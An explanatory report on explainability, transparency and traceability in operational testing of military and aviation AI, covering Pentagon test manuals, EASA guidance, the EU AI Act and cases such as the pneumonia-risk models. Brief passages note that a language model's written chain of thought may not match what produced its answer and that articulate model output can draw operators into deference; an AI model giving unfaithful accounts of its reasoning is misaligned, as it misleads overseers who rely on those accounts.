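# Explainability and transparency in the operational assessment of AI systems

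## What does an operational assessment judge, and what do explainability and transparency mean in it?

An operational assessment is a judgement of whether a system does its job when representative users operate it in realistic conditions. Armed forces have assessed aircraft, weapons, radios and their software this way for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to assess because many AI systems learn their behaviour from examples, and even their developers often cannot tell why a particular input produced a particular output. An assessor therefore has to find out both how often the system is right and whether the people around it can understand what it does, predict it, and work out afterwards what went wrong. The properties that let people do this are usually called explainability and transparency. Much of the working vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense, which has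 written unusually detailed rules for testing AI.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing checks whether engineers have built what the contract specifies. Testers examine components, subsystems and the integration of hardware and software, and compare measured performance with the technical specification. Operational testing measures whether the kind of people who will use the whole system can accomplish the mission with it in its planned environment. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study of testing in the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional order for aircraft. A design must pass developmental testing before it moves on to operational testing, and failing either sends it back to the engineers.

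The handover to the crew matters for explainability because the engineers who could guess the cause of an odd output are usually absent from operational testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) allows the contractor's employees to take part only to the extent that they will in real deployments. The crew therefore has to get the understanding it needs from the system itself, the manuals or training.

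Under the same instruction, operational testers judge operational effectiveness and operational suitability. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which the unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. The unit includes its people, so a classifier with excellent accuracy contributes nothing if its crew ignores it. Operational suitability is the degree to which a force can place the system in the field and keep it working there. The considerations include reliability, maintainability, safety, the human interface, documentation and training. Neither definition mentions explainability, but it affects both. A crew that misreads an output is less effective, and a system is harder to maintain if a technician cannot trace its faults.

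US defence also uses "operational assessment" more narrowly, for one of five types of operational test event. Testers may run this event on a pre-production system to inform an interim decision or an early fielding, but for major programmes it cannot replace the full initial operational test. In the broader sense, the phrase refers to the judgement that all five types of event support.

The old sequence of developmental testing followed by operational testing is hard to apply to AI. Developers retrain models as operating conditions change, so the system in use may differ from the one that passed the test. If they do not retrain, the model may suffer drift, a loss of performance as conditions move away from those in its training data. The National Academies committee concluded that a process that sharply separates the two kinds of testing fails for AI. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for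 Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue that testers have also concentrated on the performance and reliability of the technical artefact and neglected how it fits together with its operators. Most questions about explainability concern that fit.

### Why a network is opaque when every number in it is readable

A formula for a lorry's fuel consumption might add 0.8 litres per hundred kilometres for each tonne of load. Anyone can see what that number means, notice if it is absurd, and predict how much more fuel an extra two tonnes will take.

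A neural network is also a formula. Each of its units, called neurons, multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. A greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels supplies 40,000 inputs, so a first layer of 1,000 neurons, each connected to every pixel, has 40 million weights. An engineer can print them all. If the weight between one pixel and one neuron is −0.0183, the engineer can see what happens to that pixel's brightness inside that neuron, but can't tell from the weight alone how it helps the network distinguish tanks from lorries. Its effect on the final label depends on the other weights and on the rest of the picture. The training procedure arrived at this value because, together with all the other weights, it reduced errors on the examples, and nobody chose it to stand for anything.

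The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes this point when it says that the parameters of such models lack natural interpretations. The guidebook leaves aside AI that follows rules written by people, such as expert systems, which it treats as "just software" for testing purposes. Opacity in this sense is different from secrecy, because a network can be impossible to interpret even after a laboratory publishes all its weights, and a formula that a vendor hides can be simple.

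Test results are harder to extrapolate for a network than for the fuel formula. An engineer who tries the formula on a few trips learns a good deal about how it will do on all the others. A network can react sharply to changes in the input that are too small for a person to notice, so a correct answer on one image is weak evidence that it will get similar images right. If each pixel can take 256 shades, the number of possible 200-by-200 images has more than 96,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise, but the ones that matter still outnumber any test set. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore warns that a model can do well on its test cases by chance, and that stakeholders need assurance that it reaches its answers for the right reasons.

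### Explanation, transparency, traceability and interpretability

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office distinguishes explanation, transparency and traceability, which people treat as the same in ordinary speech. Explanation concerns the reasons the system itself gives for what it did. Transparency is a general understanding of how the system reaches decisions. Traceability concerns the reasons people can deduce for themselves.

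For a system that names vehicles in aerial photographs, an explanation might be a coloured patch over the part of the picture that most influenced the label "tank". Transparency would come from a document recording that the developers trained the model on summer daylight images of a few vehicle types. For traceability, the system would have to store the photograph, the model version and the scores, so that an investigator could reconstruct months later how it produced the label. A system can have any of these without the others. An operator with ten seconds to decide has no time to read logs, and an investigator can't examine a coloured patch unless the system saved it.

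An explanation can also be wrong, even when it is persuasive. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what actually produced the output. Faithfulness is most in doubt for post-hoc explanations, which a tool computes after the fact for a model that people cannot understand directly. One of the most common types is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, as in the coloured patch. A chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, seems more direct but may also be unfaithful.

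Explainability is the degree to which a system or a tool can supply such reasons in a form their audience can use. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how the model reaches its decisions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can interpret the model's decisions, which is close to circular and gives a tester little to measure. A neighbouring item in the manual covers how far the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when the system leaves its expected performance envelope. This item is more useful because a tester can score predictions by showing operators new scenes, asking what the system will do, and counting the correct answers.

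Other bodies define these terms differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, ties explainability to the mechanisms by which a system operates and interpretability to the meaning of its output in light of its purpose. In NIST's summary, transparency concerns what happened, explainability how, and interpretability why. By these definitions, a network whose internal workings nobody can follow might still count as interpretable if its users understand what its outputs mean for their task. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) focuses on the human teammate, who needs to understand the system's behaviour and recommendations to the degree that they affect human decisions. The Department of Defense guidebook uses another term, "visibility", for access to information about a model's decision-making.

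Because of these differences, two competent test teams could reach opposite verdicts on the same product if the contract requires an "interpretable" system without defining the term.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's belief that a system is dependable, while trustworthiness is the system's actual dependability for its intended use. Either can exist without the other. Crews may trust a bad system because its display looks authoritative, or switch off a good one after a single embarrassing error. A questionnaire about operators' trust therefore measures their beliefs, not the system's trustworthiness. The aim is appropriate reliance, in which people accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

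*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) reports that the US defence department now follows NIST's definitions of trust and trustworthiness. Trust is the standing a system has in people's minds, based on their perception and experience of it. Trustworthiness is the degree to which an information system can be expected to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, and individuals' privacy. This second definition is narrow because it uses the language of information security, and a classifier could protect all its information and still misidentify the vehicles in its images.

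NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, in the 2023 framework, comes closer to what an assessor needs. A trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics on its list. This seems right, since a clear explanation of a useless output has very little value. The list does not specify how much of one characteristic an assessor should give up for another.

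The Department of Defense guidebook has a shorter account, with three components. The first two are that the model, when people use it correctly, dependably does well what its designers built it to do and dependably avoids doing undesirable things. The third is that the people who are meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

Test images alone cannot establish that last component, however many there are, because it is a claim about a model and a crew together. The same network, with the same weights, could meet it when used by analysts who have learned where it tends to fail, but not when used by a unit that received the software last week. This component is also where explanations have their clearest role in an assessment, if they do help people to use a system correctly, which has to be tested in experiments with users.

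### One classifier and the people around it

Suppose a drone's camera feeds photographs to a classifier trained on armoured carriers, tanks and lorries. For each photograph, the classifier computes a score for each vehicle type and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The screen shows the vehicle type with the highest percentage. The classifier has no way to answer "none of these", so it always picks one of the three.

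The drone photographs a combine harvester. The raw scores are 2.0 for armoured carrier, 1.0 for tank and 0.1 for lorry, and the screen reads "armoured carrier, 66%". Scores of 12.0, 11.0 and 10.1 would have produced the same figure, because the calculation depends only on the gaps between the scores. The percentage compares the three candidates with each other but does not show whether any of them fits. An operator could easily take it for a two-in-three chance that the object is an armoured carrier. Such cases are realistic. The National Academies committee considered it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data, and gave the example of a mislabelled object that then informs a targeting decision.

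The operator has only seconds, so a patch showing which part of the machine led to the label may help, as may a warning that the image is unlike the training data. Most of all, the operator needs to have learned beforehand that the system must always pick one of three labels. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* notes that teammates can better grasp a system's limits and biases if they can see which raw data it is taking into account.

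The maintainer hears about the error the next day and needs to find its cause. The same wrong label could come from a dirty lens, which needs cleaning; a software update that resizes images badly, which calls for a return to the previous version; or a harvest season full of unfamiliar machines, which calls for retraining. The coloured patch on the operator's screen would do little to distinguish these causes, so the maintainer needs the stored image, the raw scores, the camera settings and the version history.

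A tester should have tried the model on a harvester before the drone encountered one. To do that, the tester must know the training data well enough to see what is missing from it, and have enough access to test the model on objects outside its three categories. Two standard documents help. A data card records where a dataset came from and how people collected and labelled it, and a model card sets out a model's intended uses and its measured performance under various conditions. The tester also wants to know whether the model applies the label "tank" because of the vehicle or because of the churned mud that surrounded tanks in the training photographs.

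The commander decides where the unit may use the classifier and what the unit may do in response to a label. To make those decisions, the commander needs error rates by terrain and season and one plain sentence explaining the forced choice, but doesn't need to see the coloured patch. A sensible commander who knows about the forced choice might let a label prompt a second look but forbid anyone to fire on the label alone.

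An outside overseer, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, may get involved only after someone has fired. The overseer will want to know what the classifier displayed, what else the operator could see, what the testers had told the commander, and whether anyone had recorded that the system could not output "none of these". Answering these questions requires records that the unit and the vendor kept at the time and cannot change without detection. If the system showed the operator an explanation and then discarded it, the inquiry can rely only on the operator's memory.

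## What do the rules ask assessors to check?

Three sets of rules spell out what an assessor should look for: a US Department of Defense manual on operational testing, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's material on AI in aviation, and the EU's AI Act. They differ in content and in how binding they are. The American manual directs the armed forces' own testers, much of the aviation material is still guidance or a proposal, and the relevant articles of the AI Act will not apply before December 2027.

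### The Pentagon's manual for operational testers

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024. It requires the military's test agencies to collect the data they need to judge effectiveness and suitability, and it adds a list of AI-specific matters to the measures they use for any system. Those that bear on explainability are:

- interpretability
- the department's five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI be "traceable"
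- how far users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope
- whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome
- the instructions and resources that users receive to operate, maintain and support the system

Under the last item, testers also evaluate the documentation. If the handbook for the drone classifier didn't mention the forced choice, testers could report a deficiency even if the classifier met its specification.

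The manual's definition of "traceable" is broader than the ordinary meaning, but weaker in one respect. AI is traceable if the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and design documents. The definition does not mention a log of individual outputs, so a developer could have excellent design documents and still leave an investigator with no record of what the classifier displayed on the day it mislabelled the harvester. Other paragraphs partly address this by requiring test plans to identify, through data and model versioning, how the inputs or outputs of AI components have changed over time, and by requiring test organisations to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment.

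Testers also need access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and the manual makes the programme manager, the official who runs the purchase, responsible for obtaining both for them. Test organisations are to work with the manager to ensure the contract gives them the model's architecture, its trained parameters and the settings used in training. Without such terms, a vendor can refuse, and testers can then examine only the model's outputs. The overall test strategy must include data cards and model cards, although another paragraph of the manual requires the programme to prepare them only "as necessary".

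To measure robustness, the manual requires testers to keep an independent test dataset that the developers never see, with some examples unlike the training data. This dataset could also supply the new scenes for scoring users' predictions.

Test teams must evaluate all these matters, but the manual sets no score that a system must reach on any of them. The findings "inform" the verdict on effectiveness and suitability. A team could rate interpretability as poor and still find the system effective and suitable, or rate it as good and find the system ineffective or unsuitable, without breaking a rule. For the ethical principles, the manual refers testers to a separate Responsible AI Toolkit. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office wrote the manual, can approve exceptions for programmes that the office oversees.

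A larger limit is that the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the classifier did. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The office committed to updating the manual when testing procedures for these techniques mature. The paragraph on test plans still lists hallucinations, the invented content typical of generative models, among the things planners must account for. Anyone applying the December 2024 text should check the department's directives website for a later version.

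NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications are to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methodologies, sources and procedures.

### Two kinds of explainability in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* in March 2024. The paper is for applicants, the companies that want approval for a product containing machine learning. It lists numbered objectives and, for many of them, an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of meeting the objective that EASA expects to accept. According to the foreword, the document is not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

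The paper divides explainability by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Operational explainability is for end users, which for EASA include flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. A mechanic who uses an AI tool to find cracks in X-ray images would be an end user, while an engineer who repairs the tool would belong with the developers.

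When explanations are for developers and investigators, the applicant should list who needs them, what expertise those people have and what they need the explanations for. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect bias left in the trained model, and support the case that the model has no unintended behaviours. The applicant then documents its explanation methods, which may explain the model as a whole or a single output.

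Several objectives concern what the system does while it is running. It should indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on measurements or a quantified uncertainty. It should also monitor whether its inputs stay within its operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the applicant guarantees its performance. The harvester case shows why EASA treats these as separate functions. The classifier's "66%" did not indicate a problem, but an input monitor might have flagged the picture.

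EASA is much more specific than the Pentagon about operational records. It says the applicant should provide a way to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user afterwards. Airlines use these data to monitor their own safety, designers to check for deviations such as drift, and official investigators to reconstruct accidents. The data should let investigators rebuild the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when communication between the system and the user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of a workstation. If the system is airborne, the memory that stores the data has to survive a crash.

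EASA requires evidence that a trained model performs as intended, which it calls "learning assurance", as a precondition for explainability. It states that "without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical", so explanations do not replace evidence of performance. NIST similarly treats validity and reliability as the base for everything else.

### What the pilot should get from an explanation

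To let people assess operational explainability in practice, EASA breaks it into five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. One of EASA's own examples, an AI assistant that recommends where to divert a flight, helps show what these attributes require.

The explanation should be clear enough for the pilot to understand it correctly and act on it. It is relevant if the pilot can use it to judge whether the recommended airport is a sensible choice. That could mean showing the goal behind the recommendation (such as the shortest flight or the least fuel), the weight given to each factor, and the source of the weather data. The source matters because weather reports from different sources can disagree, and two pilots may argue without realizing that they are relying on different reports.

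EASA expects the level of abstraction, meaning the amount of detail in an explanation, to vary with the user's expertise, the time available and the trust the user already has in the system. A long explanation takes effort to read and may be useless in an emergency, but a terse one may leave the pilot unable to follow the recommendation. Where the system allows it, users should be able to adjust the level of detail.

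In EASA's example of when to explain an action, a system that can lower the undercarriage should inform the crew before doing so, because lowering the wheels changes how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, the explanation can come after the action. The paper also recognises "latent explainability", the knowledge from training that lets users work out for themselves why a system acted as it did. Knowing about the classifier's forced choice would be an example.

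In its only sentence on validity, EASA says the applicant should ensure that the specified explanation is valid for each output relevant to the user's task. It doesn't define validity or give an anticipated means of compliance, though it gives paragraphs of advice on detail and timing. This is the weakest point in the paper, because validity is the attribute closest to faithfulness. An assistant could give a pilot a clear, relevant and prompt but false explanation of why it chose an airport.

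A British project has had to fill this gap itself. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) applies EASA's objectives to AI agents that direct simulated air traffic. Reviewers can use the simulation logs to examine the agents' behaviour, and the display can show the agents' plans as the strips that controllers work with. For validity, the project relies on human-in-the-loop assessments of the agents' planning. Expert controllers are well placed to judge whether a plan is sound, but their approval does not establish that the agent issued its instructions because of that plan.

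The amount of explanation EASA expects in operation depends on how much authority the system has:

| Level | What the system does | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds information, such as an enhanced display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules for interfaces |
| 1B | Supports a decision, such as where to divert | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | Enough to cooperate, weighed against the effort of taking it in |
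| 2B | Shares strategies and adjusts the division of work, such as a virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a common goal |
| 3A | Acts independently, with a person able to override it | Enough to decide when to override |
| 3B | Acts with no end user | None during operation |

The bottom row applies only to end users. EASA expects engineers, authorities and investigators to need explainability at every level. Investigators would rely on recorders most when an aircraft is fully autonomous, because no crew could describe what happened.

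### From concept paper to regulation

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. Its terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 02 the starting point. On 10 November 2025 the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary written for drone operators, lists operational explainability among the draft's requirements for human-centred design. According to the summary, the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

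Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* includes remarks from EASA on other parts of the proposal. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. Certified systems could not keep learning in service. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process. This would also make traceability easier, because an investigator would know that the model did not alter itself between two flights.

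The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in the same article. It considers "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation. Read literally, that would rule out most neural networks, including ones that EASA's approach would allow with enough evidence of performance, monitoring and explanation.

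None of this was final by autumn 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. On 3 June 2026, the agency released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3 applications (EASA, 2026). Comments on it closed on 12 August.

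In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA said the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". It also warned that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

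### The EU AI Act and its postponed dates

EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, that contains Articles 12, 13 and 14. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, one reason for the act is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they may be unable to tell whether it treated someone unfairly, for instance in hiring. The three articles apply to "high-risk" systems, such as safety components in transport infrastructure, software for robot-assisted surgery, and tools that sort job applications or score credit.

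The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires in Article 12 that high-risk systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. Article 13 requires that the system's operation be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The system must come with instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, limitations and maintenance. The instructions must also describe any capability the system has to help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider does not breach the article merely because its system lacks such a capability.

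Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. Like the Pentagon's item on prediction, it concerns what people can do rather than what appears on a screen. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion.

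These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act a few days before that date. The National Law Review identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, and according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* it took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

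- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products that EU product-safety law already covers

The rules for machinery are different, because the amendment took it out of the directly applicable high-risk rules and gave the Commission until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into separate machinery legislation. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no warning, and a safety representative has no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point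 out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

The act also has limited reach in defence and aviation, the two fields with the most developed assessment rules. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it affects certified aviation products mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. A military test team therefore cannot rely on Article 12 to demand logs, and a civil aviation authority will get its equivalent from the rules that result from EASA's proposals.

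### The American turn towards speed

US policy changed direction in January 2026, when the Pentagon released its AI Acceleration Strategy. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring. The strategy also required the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of release.

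National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and kept the one-month schedule. One of its four pillars is assurance that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to provide that assurance and directs no money to it.

Congress requires operational testing of major programmes by statute. But the list in Manual 5000.101, which includes items on interpretability and prediction, is departmental policy, so the board can apparently waive it.

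There is a reasonable case for speed, because developers now release new models so often that a year-long test may end after people have stopped using the model. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the policy, agree that many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, and argue that military advantage depends more on how widely a force adopts a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first. There is also real demand. Kane and Chaudhry report that in the campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

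The same example also counts against this view, because Claude is generative AI, which the December 2024 manual excludes. A generative model was being used to help select targets while the department's most specific AI testing rules applied to simpler classifiers. Testers of generative models had only the general instruction on operational testing.

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that language models encourage operators to defer to them by writing articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. They add that if nobody has identified how a model fails, operators will learn to distrust it and work around it, so a rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark in which frontier models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual queries. The benchmark dates from 2025 and the models tested have since been replaced, so the figures are poor evidence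 of current error rates. The wide spread is more informative, because a crew that has seen a model do well on one task has learned little about how it will do on the next.

The argument about distrust seems the stronger of the two, because it holds even for someone who cares only about rapid adoption. Accepting it does not mean that every new model needs the full traditional sequence of tests. A month is enough time to find out whether trained users can predict a model's most common failures on their own tasks, if a test team, scenarios and users are ready when the model arrives. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the department has not built that capacity. On 1 May the department raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure.

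### How much the rules leave to judgement

All these texts use flexible terms for how much understanding they require. The Pentagon's definition of traceability calls for "appropriate" understanding, the AI Act for operation that is "sufficiently" transparent, and EASA for explanation "fit" for its context. This flexibility is justified because no fixed standard would suit both the operator and the investigator, but it leaves someone to decide what is enough, and the regimes give that decision to different people. Under EASA's concept paper, the applicant first characterises the need for explanation and then shows that its product meets it, so a company can draft the standard for its own product unless the authority objects. The Pentagon's manual leaves more of the decision to the test team, which has no product to sell but may lack an agreed standard.

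The regimes also differ in what they require most firmly. EASA's firmest requirements are for records, including the memory that must survive a crash. The manual's are for testers' access to data and models, and for evaluating real users. A system could do well on the manual's prediction item without displaying any explanations, if it behaved regularly and its crew were well trained. The AI Act's firmest requirements are for the overseer's powers to disregard the output or stop the system.

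The rules give assessors very little help in judging whether an explanation is true. EASA requires explanations to be valid but does not say how to establish validity. The manual's interpretability item covers only whether people can interpret the model's decisions, and an operator with a misleading display may interpret a decision easily but wrongly. Under any of these regimes, an assessor could confirm that an explanation exists, that it arrives in time and that users understand it, and still not know whether it describes what the model did.

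## How can a system that performs its task well fail because its decisions are opaque?

A test score is an average over the cases that the testers chose. A system with a high score has done its task well on those cases, but it can still fail the unit that receives it if nobody can tell how it reaches its answers. This can happen in four ways:

- The model gives right answers for the wrong reasons and breaks when conditions change.
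- Users can't tell when to rely on it, so they accept its errors or ignore its correct answers.
- Maintainers can't find the cause of a fault, so the system stays out of service or returns with the fault still in it.
- The people who must approve or defend a decision can't justify it.

Any of the four can end a system's use, even if the system is usually right.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

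Suppose every tank in a classifier's training photographs stands on mud and every lorry on tarmac. A model that detects mud will then do as well as one that detects tanks. The usual test, on photographs held back from training, would not reveal the error, because the tanks in those photographs stand on mud too. Even ten thousand of them would only give a precise estimate of how well the model recognises tanks on mud. The error would appear only when the model was given a tank on tarmac.

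A model can also pass a small test by luck. If it is right 68 per cent of the time in some condition, it has about a 15 per cent chance of labelling five test photographs from that condition correctly in a row. With 20 photographs, the chance falls below one in 2,000. More photographs reduce this risk, but they do not help when every photograph shares a coincidence such as the mud. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that a model can pass a sparse test by luck and recommends examining its reasons at two stages. Early in development, knowing the reasons helps developers find and fix the cases where the model is likely to fail. Later, it helps testers predict whether the model will work on data unlike the first dataset.

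The best-known example comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived. The figure was 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a single weight.

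Another of the methods was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where effective treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive.

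Accuracy tests on the hospitals' own records could not have exposed this, because the asthma patients in those records did survive more often. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network could have recommended sending them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

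Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. It showed the same asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care. The original team had readable models too but hadn't noticed either of these patterns, so a readable model helps only if someone reads it carefully. The newer model was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives in the comparison, at 0.857 against 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. That result may not carry over to photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself, unlike the 46 medical features in the pneumonia data.

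The pneumonia case was a near miss because nobody used the neural networks on patients, so it doesn't show how many people they would have harmed. In late 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a recent test in which the accuracy of an experimental target-recognition program did collapse. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, relayed by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) on 13 December, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in a slanting view from one sensor. It then had to find several missiles in data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down. The program was correct about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence figure was 90 per cent.

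Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces can't always solve that problem by collecting more, because pedestrians are much easier to photograph from every angle than another country's missiles. But the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so either could have caused the drop, and the article doesn't give the number of images. There is also no evidence of which features the program relied on, so a shortcut like the mud is only one possibility. Still, the confidence figure clearly didn't reflect the drop, and a crew with nothing else to go on would have trusted the program most of the time.

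### Users who cannot tell when to rely on it

Suppose a classifier labels 98 per cent of vehicles correctly in open terrain and 68 per cent in forest. In the trials, one photograph in ten shows forest, so the classifier scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95 per cent. A unit then uses it on a mission where six in ten show forest. Its score drops to 0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 68 = 80 per cent, although the model has not changed.

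The unit also has analysts who can label the photographs by eye and get 85 per cent right in either terrain. For every 1,000 photographs on the mission, the results depend on how the operators divide the work:

| What the operators do | Photographs the analysts examine | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every label from the classifier | 0 | 800 |
| Pass 600 photographs, chosen at random, to the analysts | 600 | 830 |
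| Switch the classifier off | 1,000 | 850 |
| Pass the 600 forest photographs to the analysts | 600 | 902 |

An operator who knows only the classifier's trial score of 95 per cent has good reason to accept all its labels, since it seems to beat the analysts by ten points. An operator who discovers that its accuracy has fallen to 80 per cent on this mission, but not where the errors lie, does best to switch it off, which wastes its excellent performance in open terrain. Operators who know that the errors are concentrated in the forest can cut them from 200 to 98, and the classifier and analysts together then do better than either alone.

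By the same arithmetic, the classifier's accuracy falls by 0.3 points for each percentage point of forest, so it drops below the analysts' 85 per cent once forest makes up more than about 43 per cent of the photographs. Beyond that point, the classifier is no longer worth using by itself. A commander who knew the two separate scores could work this out before the mission, but one who knew only the single score of 95 per cent could not.

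Operators don't need to recognise the boundary perfectly. If they mistake a tenth of the forest photographs for open terrain, the team loses about ten correct labels in 1,000. A shortage of analysts matters more. If the analysts have time for only 300 of the forest photographs, the team labels about 851 of the 1,000 correctly, roughly as many as the analysts would if they examined them all themselves.

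Military crews have made both kinds of mistake, rejecting a system that might have helped and trusting one that was wrong. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes tests in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put AI assistants into fighter cockpits. At least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the opposite error, made during the 2003 Iraq war. A Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its American crew fired in self-defence, killing the two men on board. A Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the battery's autonomous operation. With so many causes, we cannot conclude that an explanation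 on the screen would have saved the aircraft. Experiments with users are needed to establish whether such explanations help people rely on a system only when it is right.

### Faults that maintainers cannot find

An opaque system can also spend too much time out of service. Suppose a system works for 30 days at a time and then needs a two-day repair. It is available for 30 days out of every 32, or 94 per cent of the time. If the repair takes 15 days because technicians can't identify the fault, availability falls to 30 days out of 45, or 67 per cent. The system is equally accurate in both cases while it is running, so an accuracy test would not show the difference.

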